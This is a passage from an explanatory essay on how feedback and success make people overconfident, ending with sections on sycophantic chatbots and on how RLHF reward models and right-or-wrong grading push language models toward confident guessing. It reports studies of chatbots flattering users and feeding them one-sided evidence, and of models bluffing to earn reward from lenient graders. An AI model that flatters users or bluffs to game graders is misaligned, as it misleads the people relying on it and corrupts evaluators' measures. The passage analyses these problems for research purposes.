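People learned equally well in the gain and loss conditions, but their average confidence was 85% for gains and 77% for losses. Winning money seems to have made them surer that they were choosing well. Seeing what the other symbol would have paid removed most of the overconfidence. People who see only the results of their own choices lack that comparison, like Ruth, who never finds out how her rejected applicants would have done. With only 18 participants, though, the overall 4-point average is not clearly different from zero.

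People can stay overconfident even when they get feedback after every choice. In *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes*, Salem-Garcia, Palminteri and Lebreton (2023) use data from several experiments to propose a two-step explanation. First, people give more weight to outcomes that confirm their choices, so they overvalue the options they choose. Then, when they judge whether they chose correctly, they give too much weight to the learned value of the chosen option.

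The second step can create overconfidence even if the learned values are accurate. Suppose one pair of symbols pays out 80% and 60% of the time, and another pays out 40% and 20%. The better symbol should be about equally easy to identify in both pairs, because the difference is 20 points in each. But a person who looks mainly at the value of the chosen symbol will feel surer about choosing the 80% symbol than the 40% one. Salem-Garcia and colleagues also found that people whose choices showed stronger learning biases tended to have more biased confidence. This correlation between individuals supports their explanation, but the researchers did not change anyone's learning rates to test whether confidence would change too.

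### Traders who take the credit

Overconfidence that comes from weighing successes more than failures isn't always permanent. In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), the economists Gervais and Odean modelled traders who start out unsure of their ability and take too much credit when their forecasts come true. In their model, a trader's expected overconfidence rises early in her career and later declines as she gains experience.

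Suppose half of all new traders are skilled and get 80% of their forecasts right, while the other half get 40% right. A trader who reasons correctly doubles her estimated odds of being skilled after each correct forecast, because skilled traders are twice as likely to make one. She divides the odds by three after each wrong forecast, because skilled traders are wrong 20% of the time and unskilled traders 60%. A biased trader gives herself 50% too much credit for a correct forecast, so she triples the odds instead of doubling them. After a wrong forecast, she still divides them by three, as she should.

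| Forecasts made | Average belief that one is skilled, biased traders | Average for traders who reason correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 8 | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 51% | 50% |

Overconfidence peaks after eight forecasts, when the average biased trader expects to get 65% of her forecasts right but the true average is 60%. Early on, traders have little evidence about themselves, so the extra credit they give their successes can easily lead them to think they are skilled. But an unskilled trader is wrong 60% of the time, so her failures eventually outweigh even her inflated successes. Skilled traders correctly become sure that they are skilled.

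A much stronger bias would not fade. If traders multiplied the odds that they were skilled by more than about 5.2 after each correct forecast, the unskilled ones would eventually become certain of it.

The fading also depends on the simplifying assumption that the traders in this example believe their accuracy must be either 40% or 80%. A long record makes it clear which is closer. Karim isn't limited to two values, so he can settle at 82% and stay there. His case is more realistic in this respect, because most people think of their ability as a matter of degree.

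### Blaming the world

A person who is too sure of her ability may explain disappointing results by concluding that circumstances are worse than they are. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) used a model to show how this can lead to worse and worse decisions, a process they call *misguided learning*. Götte and Kozakiewicz tested a simplified version of the model in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2022).

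In the simplified version, a person's results depend on her ability, on the state of the world, and on how well her actions fit that state. Imagine a shopkeeper called Nadia who has to order the right amount of stock for the demand in her town. Her monthly profit, compared with that of an ordinary shop, is

$$\text{profit} = \text{skill} + \text{demand} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{order} - \text{demand}|$$

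Her skill and the town's demand are both average, which counts as 0. She is right about demand at first, but she believes her skill is 2 and never reconsiders. Each month she orders the amount that matches her belief about demand, sees her profit, and works out what demand must have been.

| Month | Order | Profit she expects | Actual profit | Her new belief about demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.3 |
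| 2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Eventually | −4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

In the first month, Nadia makes exactly the right decision but is disappointed by the result. She concludes that demand is weak and orders less. This lowers her profit, so she concludes that demand is even weaker. She stops changing her mind only when her profit is as bad as she expects. By then her error about demand is twice as large as her error about her own skill, and her results seem to confirm both beliefs.

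An equally underconfident shopkeeper does much less damage. If she believes her skill is −2, her first month's profit exceeds her expectations, so she decides demand must be 4. She then orders too much, is disappointed, and settles on an estimate of 1.3.

Götte and Kozakiewicz gave 171 men, mostly students in Bonn, an IQ test. A week later, they asked the men how they thought they ranked in their group. The men then tried to guess hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses for each number. After a guess, they saw a score that depended on the hidden number, the distance between the number and their guess, and their actual rank on the IQ test. They also had tables showing which combinations of rank and hidden number would produce each score, so they could reconsider their estimate of their rank.

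Before the guessing task, 79 of the men ranked themselves too high, by about 30 percentiles on average, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. The researchers told everyone to start with a guess of 0. On the second, third and fourth guesses, the overconfident men guessed too low by an average of 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5, so more feedback made them less accurate. In comparison rounds, the score they saw after their second and third guesses was still calculated from their first guess, so it gave them no new information. Their guesses in those rounds were too low by 3.1, 2.7 and 2.7, and did not drift lower. Men who were more overconfident at the start also ended up further from the right number.

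The effect was about 40% smaller than the model predicted, mainly because some men reconsidered their rank. Over the whole task, the average overconfidence of the 79 men fell from 29.4 percentiles to 16.5. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers selected these men for their high first estimates of themselves. Almost 80% of them were still overconfident at the end. Repeated experience increased their errors about the hidden numbers but not their overconfidence about themselves.

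To test whether pride played a part, Götte and Kozakiewicz ran the same task with 155 other men, whose scores depended on a stranger's IQ rank. Among men who overestimated the relevant rank, final guesses were about 1.1 further from the hidden number when the rank was their own than when it was a stranger's. Men who overestimated a stranger's rank also showed some misguided learning, so a mistaken starting belief is enough to cause it, though pride makes it worse.

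### Do people really blame others?

*Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame failures on other people or on luck. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) shows that this can happen even when people reason correctly about feedback, if they start with too high an opinion of themselves.

Suppose a translator is either good or poor, and a text is equally likely to be easy or hard. A good translator succeeds with 90% of easy texts and 50% of hard ones, and a poor translator succeeds with 50% and 10%. Omar is 90% sure that he is good, and Lena is 50% sure that she is. Both update their beliefs correctly after one job.

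| | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure, chance that the text was hard | 79% | 70% |
| After a success, chance that the text was easy | 65% | 70% |

Omar blames the text more than Lena does when he fails and gives it less credit when he succeeds. He weighs good and bad news correctly, and his only mistake is the belief he started with. He still seems to be making excuses to an observer who knows that half of all translators are poor.

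In *An Unlucky Feeling* (Grossman and Owens, 2010), students and staff at a Californian university took a ten-question logic quiz and then received a slip showing the sum of their score and a random number from −2 to 2. They knew that the slip was as likely to overstate their score as to understate it by the same amount. On average, they overestimated their scores by 1.4 points before the quiz, 1.1 points after it and 0.7 points after reading the slip, so they tended to believe that the slip understated their score. But they did not respond differently to good and bad news, and if anything they responded slightly too strongly to the slip. People estimating someone else's score were accurate, on average, after reading the slip.

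Honest feedback removed about 40% of the overestimation that remained after the quiz, but before a second, similar quiz, participants overestimated their scores almost as much as they had before the first. They seem to have learned how they did on one quiz but not much about how good they were at quizzes. Grossman and Owens point out that earlier experiments in which people learned more from good news had asked about rank, such as who was more intelligent or attractive, while theirs asked people how many questions they had answered correctly. People may find it easier to judge their scores fairly than to judge how they compare with others.

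*No one to blame* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2018) tested more directly whether people shift blame, using two-person teams. Participants received feedback that depended on both their own ability and a teammate's. They took too much credit for good news and gave too little weight to bad news, but they did not blame their teammates for it. The researchers rejected self-attribution bias as usually defined, because participants largely ignored the bad news. The published version, *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024), adds a follow-up experiment that replaced the teammate with a random factor and found that people then updated their beliefs about themselves without bias. Working with someone else seems to make it easier to judge the evidence unfairly, even for people who don't hold the other person responsible.

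Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in *Blaming luck, claiming skill* that people blamed luck for their failures more often than they credited it for their successes. Participants tapped cartoon moles as they popped up on a touchscreen. During some periods, success depended on tapping close enough to the centre of the mole, and during others it was random. After each tap, participants said whether they thought skill or chance had decided the result, and how confident they were in that answer. The analysis included 51 people.

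Some of this was reasonable, because successes were slightly more common when skill mattered (56% against 50%). But the researchers' model of people's answers suggested that people also thought a tap could land almost twice as far from the centre as it really could and still count as a hit. Someone who wrongly thinks she hit the target has good reason to suspect chance when she is told that she missed. Removing this error from the model worsened its fit to people's answers much more than removing the uneven weighting of good and bad news did. As with Omar, much of the apparent excuse-making could come from people overestimating their own skill.

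The confidence ratings in this experiment measured how sure people were about the cause of a result, not how sure they were that their next tap would succeed. After a failure, people were more confident when the results were random than when they depended on skill, but there was no such difference after a success. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias made people overconfident in blaming outside causes for their failures, but not in crediting themselves for their successes.

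People can also learn too much from failure. If Karim's two learning rates were reversed, he would estimate his success rate at 33% instead of 82%. *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which people changed their beliefs about their own performance more after bad news than after good. In the paper's own experiment, 99 people estimated quantities such as the heights of buildings and received made-up feedback on their performance. Those who began with lower expectations gave relatively more weight to bad feedback. This suggests that people may favour feedback that fits what they already believe, whether or not it is flattering.

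People often start with too high an opinion of their work, and accurate feedback only partly corrects it. In some tasks, they also give extra weight to results that confirm their choices or beliefs. Both patterns are better supported than a general habit of taking credit for successes and shifting blame for failures. Either pattern can make overconfidence last, though neither necessarily makes it grow without limit.

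People can also become set in their beliefs quickly. Schröder and colleagues reversed the feedback in a second session, up to a day after the first. People who had heard mostly good news about their estimates of height, for instance, now heard mostly bad news. They had grown more confident in their beliefs during the first session, and those beliefs were resistant to the new feedback, even though they were based on only 20 trials for each type of estimate.

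A change of surroundings may help more than more of the same feedback. In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, overconfident people are too easily dissatisfied with their circumstances, so they keep moving to new ones. If they do badly everywhere, they can no longer blame the place, and they gradually lower their opinion of themselves. Underconfident people may never find out that they are wrong, because they credit their surprisingly good results to a good environment and stay where they are. Nadia could test her belief about her town by opening a second shop in another one. If its profits were just as disappointing, weak local demand would be a less convincing explanation.

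## Does experience of success make people overconfident?

Good results raise people's confidence even when their work has not improved. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide who receives positive feedback and when. Career records are weaker evidence because people who succeed may differ from others in skill, luck and initial confidence.

### Scores that had nothing to do with performance

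Van Marcke, Le Denmat and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, gave students three quick visual tasks, such as deciding whether a field of 80 dots contained more red or more blue. In the first experiment, students practised each task for 120 trials. After every 24, they saw a score that supposedly compared them with earlier participants. The computer actually drew the scores at random from a preset range. Each student got good scores on one task, average scores on another and bad scores on the third. They then did 216 more trials of each task without feedback, and after each answer rated their confidence from 1 ("certainly wrong") to 6 ("certainly correct").

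In the second experiment, students received accurate feedback on whether each practice answer was right. They practised one task on easy trials only, another on average trials and the third on hard ones, and answered 95%, 79% and 60% of these correctly. The test that followed had the same mix of difficulty for every task.

| Mean confidence in the test (1 to 6) | Good results in practice | Average results | Poor results |
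|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: made-up scores | 4.79 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Experiment 2: honest feedback, varied difficulty | 4.88 | 4.86 | 4.64 |

The type of practice had no detectable effect on accuracy in the test. Every student went through all three conditions, so differences in personality can't explain the result either. This is strong evidence that feedback changes confidence.

The effects are small, though, and poor results had more influence than good ones. In the second experiment, raising the success rate in practice from 60% to 79% added 0.22 points to later confidence on a six-point scale, but raising it from 79% to 95% added only 0.02. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy. The students were more confident after good results than after bad ones, but it isn't clear whether good results made them overconfident or bad results made them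 underconfident.

Van Marcke and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which a person collects noisy evidence until she has enough to choose. How sure she should then be depends on how good she is at the task, because the same impression is worth more from a sharper eye. In the simplest version of the model, the odds that her choice is right are

$$e^{2vx/\sigma^2}$$

where x is the evidence she has collected for her choice, σ is the amount of noise, and v is how fast she *believes* she takes in evidence. Suppose this gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. If good scores convince her that she takes in evidence twice as fast, the odds are squared to 9 to 1, and the same dots leave her 90% confident. In the same way, months of praise for Ines's translations in general could make her surer of a passage that none of her clients has read. This model fitted the students' ratings better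 than one in which feedback simply shifted all their ratings up or down, but the advantage was slight.

The effect lasted for the whole test without growing. In the first experiment, the difference in confidence between good and bad scores was 0.45 points in the first third of the test, 0.37 in the second and 0.30 in the last. In the second experiment, it went from 0.28 to 0.22 to 0.23. Van Marcke and colleagues suggest that a belief in one's ability could sustain itself after feedback stops, because it raises confidence in each answer, and a string of confident answers then seems to confirm the belief. If this loop exists, it was only strong enough to slow the decline here. Knowing about the scores' influence didn't reduce it. Afterwards, 18 of 49 students said the scores had affected their confidence, and the effect was no different for them than for the rest.

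### Counting only the winners

Most investors sell stocks that have gone up and hold on to those that have gone down, a habit economists call the *disposition effect*. Gödker, Jin and Odean (2021) proposed in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* that this habit makes investors overconfident, because they judge their skill by the gains and losses on stocks they have sold and pay less attention to those on stocks they still own.

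To test this, the researchers asked 301 people in the United States to pick stocks in an online game. A quarter of the stocks were good ones, with a 60% chance of rising in each period, and the rest had a 40% chance. Players bought five stocks, and in each period the computer sold one and they chose a replacement. For a randomly chosen group of 139 players, the computer sold a stock that had gone up whenever it could. For the other 162, it sold one that had gone down. Everyone could see the current price of all the stocks they held, and the researchers paid them for the value of the whole portfolio, sold or unsold.

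| Average per player, over two rounds | Computer sold winners | Computer sold losers |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks sold at a gain | 7.74 | 0.98 |
| Profit per round in the game | $17.92 | $18.01 |
| Good stocks picked, out of 18 | 5.80 | 5.76 |
| Good stocks they believed they had picked | 7.82 | 6.86 |
| Stated chance of ranking in the top half next time | 59% | 47% |

The two groups picked equally well and made the same profit, but the players whose winners had been sold were 12 percentage points more confident about their next game. Their confidence was not significantly related to their actual profits. This evidence about cause is as strong as that from the dot experiments, and it is closer to real work because the players had to make decisions and bear the consequences.

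It also compares the players' estimates with an accurate benchmark, which the six-point scale didn't allow. An accurate group would have put its average chance of finishing in the top half at 50%, so the players with realised gains were overconfident by 9 points and the players whose losers were sold were slightly underconfident. Both groups overestimated their number of good stocks, by about 2.0 for the players with realised gains and about 1.1 for the others. Roughly half of the error among players with realised gains therefore did not depend on those gains.

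The experiment shows that cashing in gains raises confidence, but not how much confidence real investors get from choosing what to sell, because the computer did the selling. Players also had no financial reason to report their beliefs carefully.

Gödker and colleagues then modeled what would happen over a longer career. Suppose a skilled investor's information about a stock is sound 60% of the time and an unskilled investor's 40% of the time. An investor starts out thinking he is equally likely to be either, and counts every sale at a gain as proof that his information was sound. Each such sale multiplies the odds he gives himself of being skilled by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After five of them the odds are 7.6 to 1, and after ten about 58 to 1. An unskilled investor who always has a winner to sell will therefore end up believing his information is sound almost 60% of the time, when the true figure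 is 40%.

He can't get much further from the truth than that, because 60% is the highest ability he thinks possible. In simulations of investors who always sold a winner if they had one, average overconfidence rose quickly over the first few sales and then levelled off. Skilled investors eventually stopped being overconfident because their high estimate of their ability was correct, while unskilled investors stayed overconfident. Gervais and Odean's traders eventually learn from their failures, but these investors hold on to their losing stocks and don't count them as failures. The obvious remedy is to judge the whole portfolio at current prices, which the players in the experiment could have done at any time.

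### Chatbots that agree

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design of the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate people's views on gun control in one group and to question them in another. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked with a chatbot about dogs and cats.

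Across the experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves higher relative to others on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is overplacement, and the effect is striking for a brief chat about politics. But political attitudes can't be checked against a correct answer, so greater certainty about gun control can't be called miscalibrated. The participants also hadn't succeeded at anything. The experiments isolate the effect of agreement very well, but they are only indirect evidence about praise for work. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

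The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which flatterers usually combine. Some chatbots offered facts on one side of the issue, while others validated the person or disagreed without giving any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, and validation for most of the effect on how much people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that picks convenient evidence may therefore raise people's confidence more than one that only praises their intelligence.

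*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains why selected evidence is so effective, without assuming that people are vain. Suppose a person is trying to discover a rule about number sequences. The true rule allows 40 sequences, and she suspects a narrower rule that allows only 10 of them. A chatbot shows her one of those 10. If she assumes the chatbot drew it at random from all the sequences the true rule allows, the example is four times as likely under her rule (1/10) as under the true one (1/40). If she began with even odds, three such examples take her to 64 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. A chatbot that really chose at random would have a 75% chance of refuting her rule with the first example.

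In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot supplied a new sequence in each of the later rounds.

| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to be flattering | 11.8% |
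| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary chatbot behaviour | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots with sycophantic instructions did. Random examples clearly helped people find the rule, but the difference between the chatbot that contradicted people and the one that confirmed their guesses was not statistically significant. The comparison of confidence may be slightly unreliable because 16% of participants in the random group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

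Naveed and Fain (2026) found less of an effect in a later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot: one told to put accuracy first, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic and one with no special instructions. Which version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the one with no special instructions, which agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found for disagreeable chatbots.

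The study could easily miss a modest effect, so its result doesn't amount to a failed replication. It had about 50 people per version, compared with about 270 per group in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment. The ordinary version was also already quite sycophantic. On a standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

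Naveed and Fain's second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of praise for one's own work. In it, 198 people drafted two emails, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the chatbots and then revised them. People expanded their drafts more after feedback from the accuracy-first version than from the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Participants also found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. If people can choose who reviews their work, many will probably choose a reviewer who agrees with them.

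### Overconfident before any success

All these experiments compare one kind of feedback with another, so they don't show how overconfident people would have been with no feedback. People seem to be quite overconfident even without it.

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, set out to show that studying solved examples makes people overconfident. When there are enough clues and few enough cases, anyone can find a rule that fits the cases by chance, and the researchers expected people to trust such rules. In each of their first six experiments, everyone studied a set of examples, such as handwriting by Americans and Europeans, but only one of two groups saw the right answer beside each example. Both groups then judged new cases and gave the probability that each judgment was right.

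| Task | Accuracy, with answers | Confidence, with answers | Accuracy, without answers | Confidence, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American or European handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Malignant or benign ulcers | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Stocks that rose or fell | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Winner among three racehorses | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| European or Asian children's drawings | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |
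| The same drawings, with a warning | 58% | 63% | 46% | 63% |

The prediction failed. In the first two tasks, people who saw the answers learned from them, to the researchers' "surprise (and chagrin)", so their extra confidence was justified. In the other tasks, seeing the answers did not raise confidence. In every row of the table, the group that had seen the answers was either less overconfident than the group that had not, or slightly underconfident.

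More importantly, the last column shows that without a single right answer to learn from, people were about 65% confident on most tasks, whether or not they could do them. In the last experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic warned participants that the task might well be impossible and invited them to answer 50% every time if they felt totally uncertain, but only 6 of 76 did. In another experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic removed the study session, and people were still 62% to 65% confident.

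They suggested that thinking of a rule is enough to make people believe in it. For example, a participant who knows nothing about ulcers may decide that a "rugal pattern" sounds malignant. Some participants may also have tested their rules circularly, using a rule to pick out clear cases and then counting those cases as support for it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of praise than their design might suggest, because nobody told the participants that they had done well. They also suggest that Ines may have been somewhat overconfident before anyone praised her.

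Some later research suggests that complete beginners are less overconfident than people who have learned a little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes the *beginner's bubble* hypothesis of the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, in which people with no knowledge or experience of a field avoid overconfidence, but become strikingly overconfident after a little learning, until their skill catches up. This is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence of Fischhoff and Slovic's groups who didn't study anything. Those people may not have felt like complete beginners, since most people have seen plenty of handwriting and children's drawings.

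### Analysts after a good year

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign success at random, so they study how people behave after succeeding. In *Does past success lead analysts to become overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst in the previous four quarters tended to make a less accurate forecast next time. Their forecasts were also further from the consensus, roughly the average of other analysts' forecasts. Hilary and Menzly think these analysts gave themselves too much credit for a short run of success and relied too much on their own opinions.

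Regression to the mean, which misled the flight instructors, doesn't explain the successful analysts' later forecasts. If forecasting were pure luck, analysts who had beaten the median four times in a row would have a 50% chance of beating it again, the same as other analysts. Regression can bring successful analysts back to their usual level but not below it, and it doesn't explain why they move away from the consensus.

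Regression to the mean could still look like overconfidence if an analyst's results outside a streak were compared with her overall average. If an analyst beats the median in 10 quarters out of 20, including a streak of four, the other 16 quarters contain only six successes. That is 38%, which looks poor next to her overall 50%. Hilary and Menzly report that their results held up with different estimation techniques and control variables, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one choice of method.

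The two halves of the finding are also linked. Averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their errors, so an analyst who moves away from the consensus will usually become less accurate. The main question is why successful analysts move away. One possibility is overconfidence. Another is that a good year makes an analyst's job safer, so she can risk standing out. A third explanation, that she had better information, fits poorly because her accuracy should then have improved.

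Nobody asked the analysts how confident they were, so the study is much weaker evidence that success causes overconfidence than the experiments are. Its advantage is that it covers professionals whose forecasts matter to them.

### Chess players who know their rating

Overconfidence can persist even when feedback is accurate and plentiful. Every serious tournament chess player has a public Elo rating that rises or falls with their results. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had been playing in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their ratings.

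The Elo scale makes it possible to translate that into results. If one player's ability is d points above another's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For d = 89, this is about 0.625, so the average player in effect expected to take 62.5% of the points against an equally rated opponent, when the correct figure is 50%. Patrick Heck, who led the study, told the Association for Psychological Science that he would not feel good about playing someone rated 89 points above him.

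A delay in updating ratings doesn't seem to fully explain why players claimed to be better than their ratings. Ratings change only after games, so a player who is improving will be better than her rating. But when Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. That share should have been far higher if the claims had been right on average and the ratings had only lagged behind.

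A year may be too short for ratings to catch up with people who seldom play. In a system that adjusts a rating by 20 times the difference between the actual and expected score, someone underrated by 89 points gains about 2.5 points per game at first and needs about 25 games to close half the gap. But slow ratings are a poor explanation for people with so much experience, because a player who plays 40 games a year would have to improve by about 100 points every year to stay 89 points ahead of her rating. Over 18.8 years, she would have to improve by almost 1,900 points, roughly the difference between a beginner and a master.

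The players with the lowest ratings overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. Chance could explain part of this. Some players have low ratings because of bad luck, and they are right to think they are better than their rating. But by the same reasoning, top-rated players have had some good luck and should have placed themselves below their ratings, and they didn't.

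The study can't show whether success causes overconfidence, because the researchers didn't vary anyone's success. The best players were the least overconfident, which might suggest that winning alone isn't enough to cause it. But tournaments often pair players who are doing about equally well, so even weak players win a fair share of their games.

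## Why does training on rewards make language models overconfident?

Language models get far more feedback than any chess player, and some of it makes their confidence less accurate. During pretraining, a *base model* learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more probable.

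Base models are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but not after.

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is a proper scoring rule. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a certain token follows a phrase 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 70%. Post-training rewards usually depend on whether people like an answer or whether it is correct, and a model can earn them without accurately estimating how likely it is to be right.

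### Rewards for approval

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response a higher number, R. The difference between two numbers implies a probability that people would prefer response A to response B:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high R. If R depends on how sure a response sounds, the language model can raise R by sounding surer.

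Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set in which one response of each pair is better, and added a line to each response stating a confidence score from 0 to 10. The scores were chosen at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, every reward model they tested favoured the copy with the high confidence score, whether the response was the better or the worse one of its pair. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the reward models favoured the worse one much more often than they did without scores.

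The size of the bias varied between reward models, and it was weaker when the researchers left out an instruction explaining the confidence scale. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contain no confidence scores, so a reward model has little chance to learn that a confidence score of 9 on a wrong answer is worse than a 2.

Even a slight bias can have a large effect, because training amplifies it. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the starting model. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards. Suppose a high confidence score adds 0.1 to a response's reward. The reward model then predicts that people would prefer that response to the same one with a low score only 52.5% of the time. But with β at 0.05, training to the optimum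 multiplies the odds of a high score by e², or about 7.4. A model that began by giving high and low scores equally often would end up giving high ones 88% of the time.

Leng and colleagues also trained models with such rewards. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama3-8B, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the model's mean confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

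| Llama3-8B, direct answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 93% |
| After ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
| After RLHF in which some prompts asked for a confidence score | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | Over 99% |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their own figures for Llama3-8B show that it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons. It seems to have done so by raising accuracy more than confidence. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, ECE rose in five of the six tests with direct answers, though never by more than 0.017.

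The last row is stronger evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In that version, a quarter of the single-exchange training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model could influence the scores directly. After this training, Llama3-8B gave nearly every answer a score close to the maximum, and its scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. ECE was higher than before RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The bias seems to distort stated confidence most when the model states its confidence during training.

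### Rewards for correctness

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human approval with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. This avoids relying on a reward model that gives confident wording higher scores. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

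Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to grading that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining has a score of 0, so answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Students have the same incentive on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

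A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)k$$

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence level t, the examiner should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). That is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it is 3 points, although the paper's text gives 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.

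Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions, and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that abstains scores 60 and the model that guesses scores about 70. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the model that guesses scores 60 + 10 − 90, or −20.

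A lenient examiner weakens the penalty for wrong answers. If the false praise rate is 0.5, half of the wrong answers earn 1 point and the other half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. The confidence threshold for answering therefore drops from 75% to 50%. This could matter for tests graded by another language model, since Kalai and colleagues note that such graders may sometimes accept incorrect bluffs.

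Kalai, Nachum and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that the instructions for each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold, so that a model can decide when to answer. They developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

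The argument is about tests, but the arithmetic also applies to training with the same scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes this connection, stating that rewards for correctness alone do not penalize guessing and often make calibration worse. (Its remedy is to add a score for accurate confidence to the reward.)

When only right answers earn a reward, GRPO, a common RLVR method, discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and becomes more probable, whether it came from a careful solution or a lucky guess. Every other attempt, including any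 that ended in "I don't know", scores −0.58 and becomes less probable.

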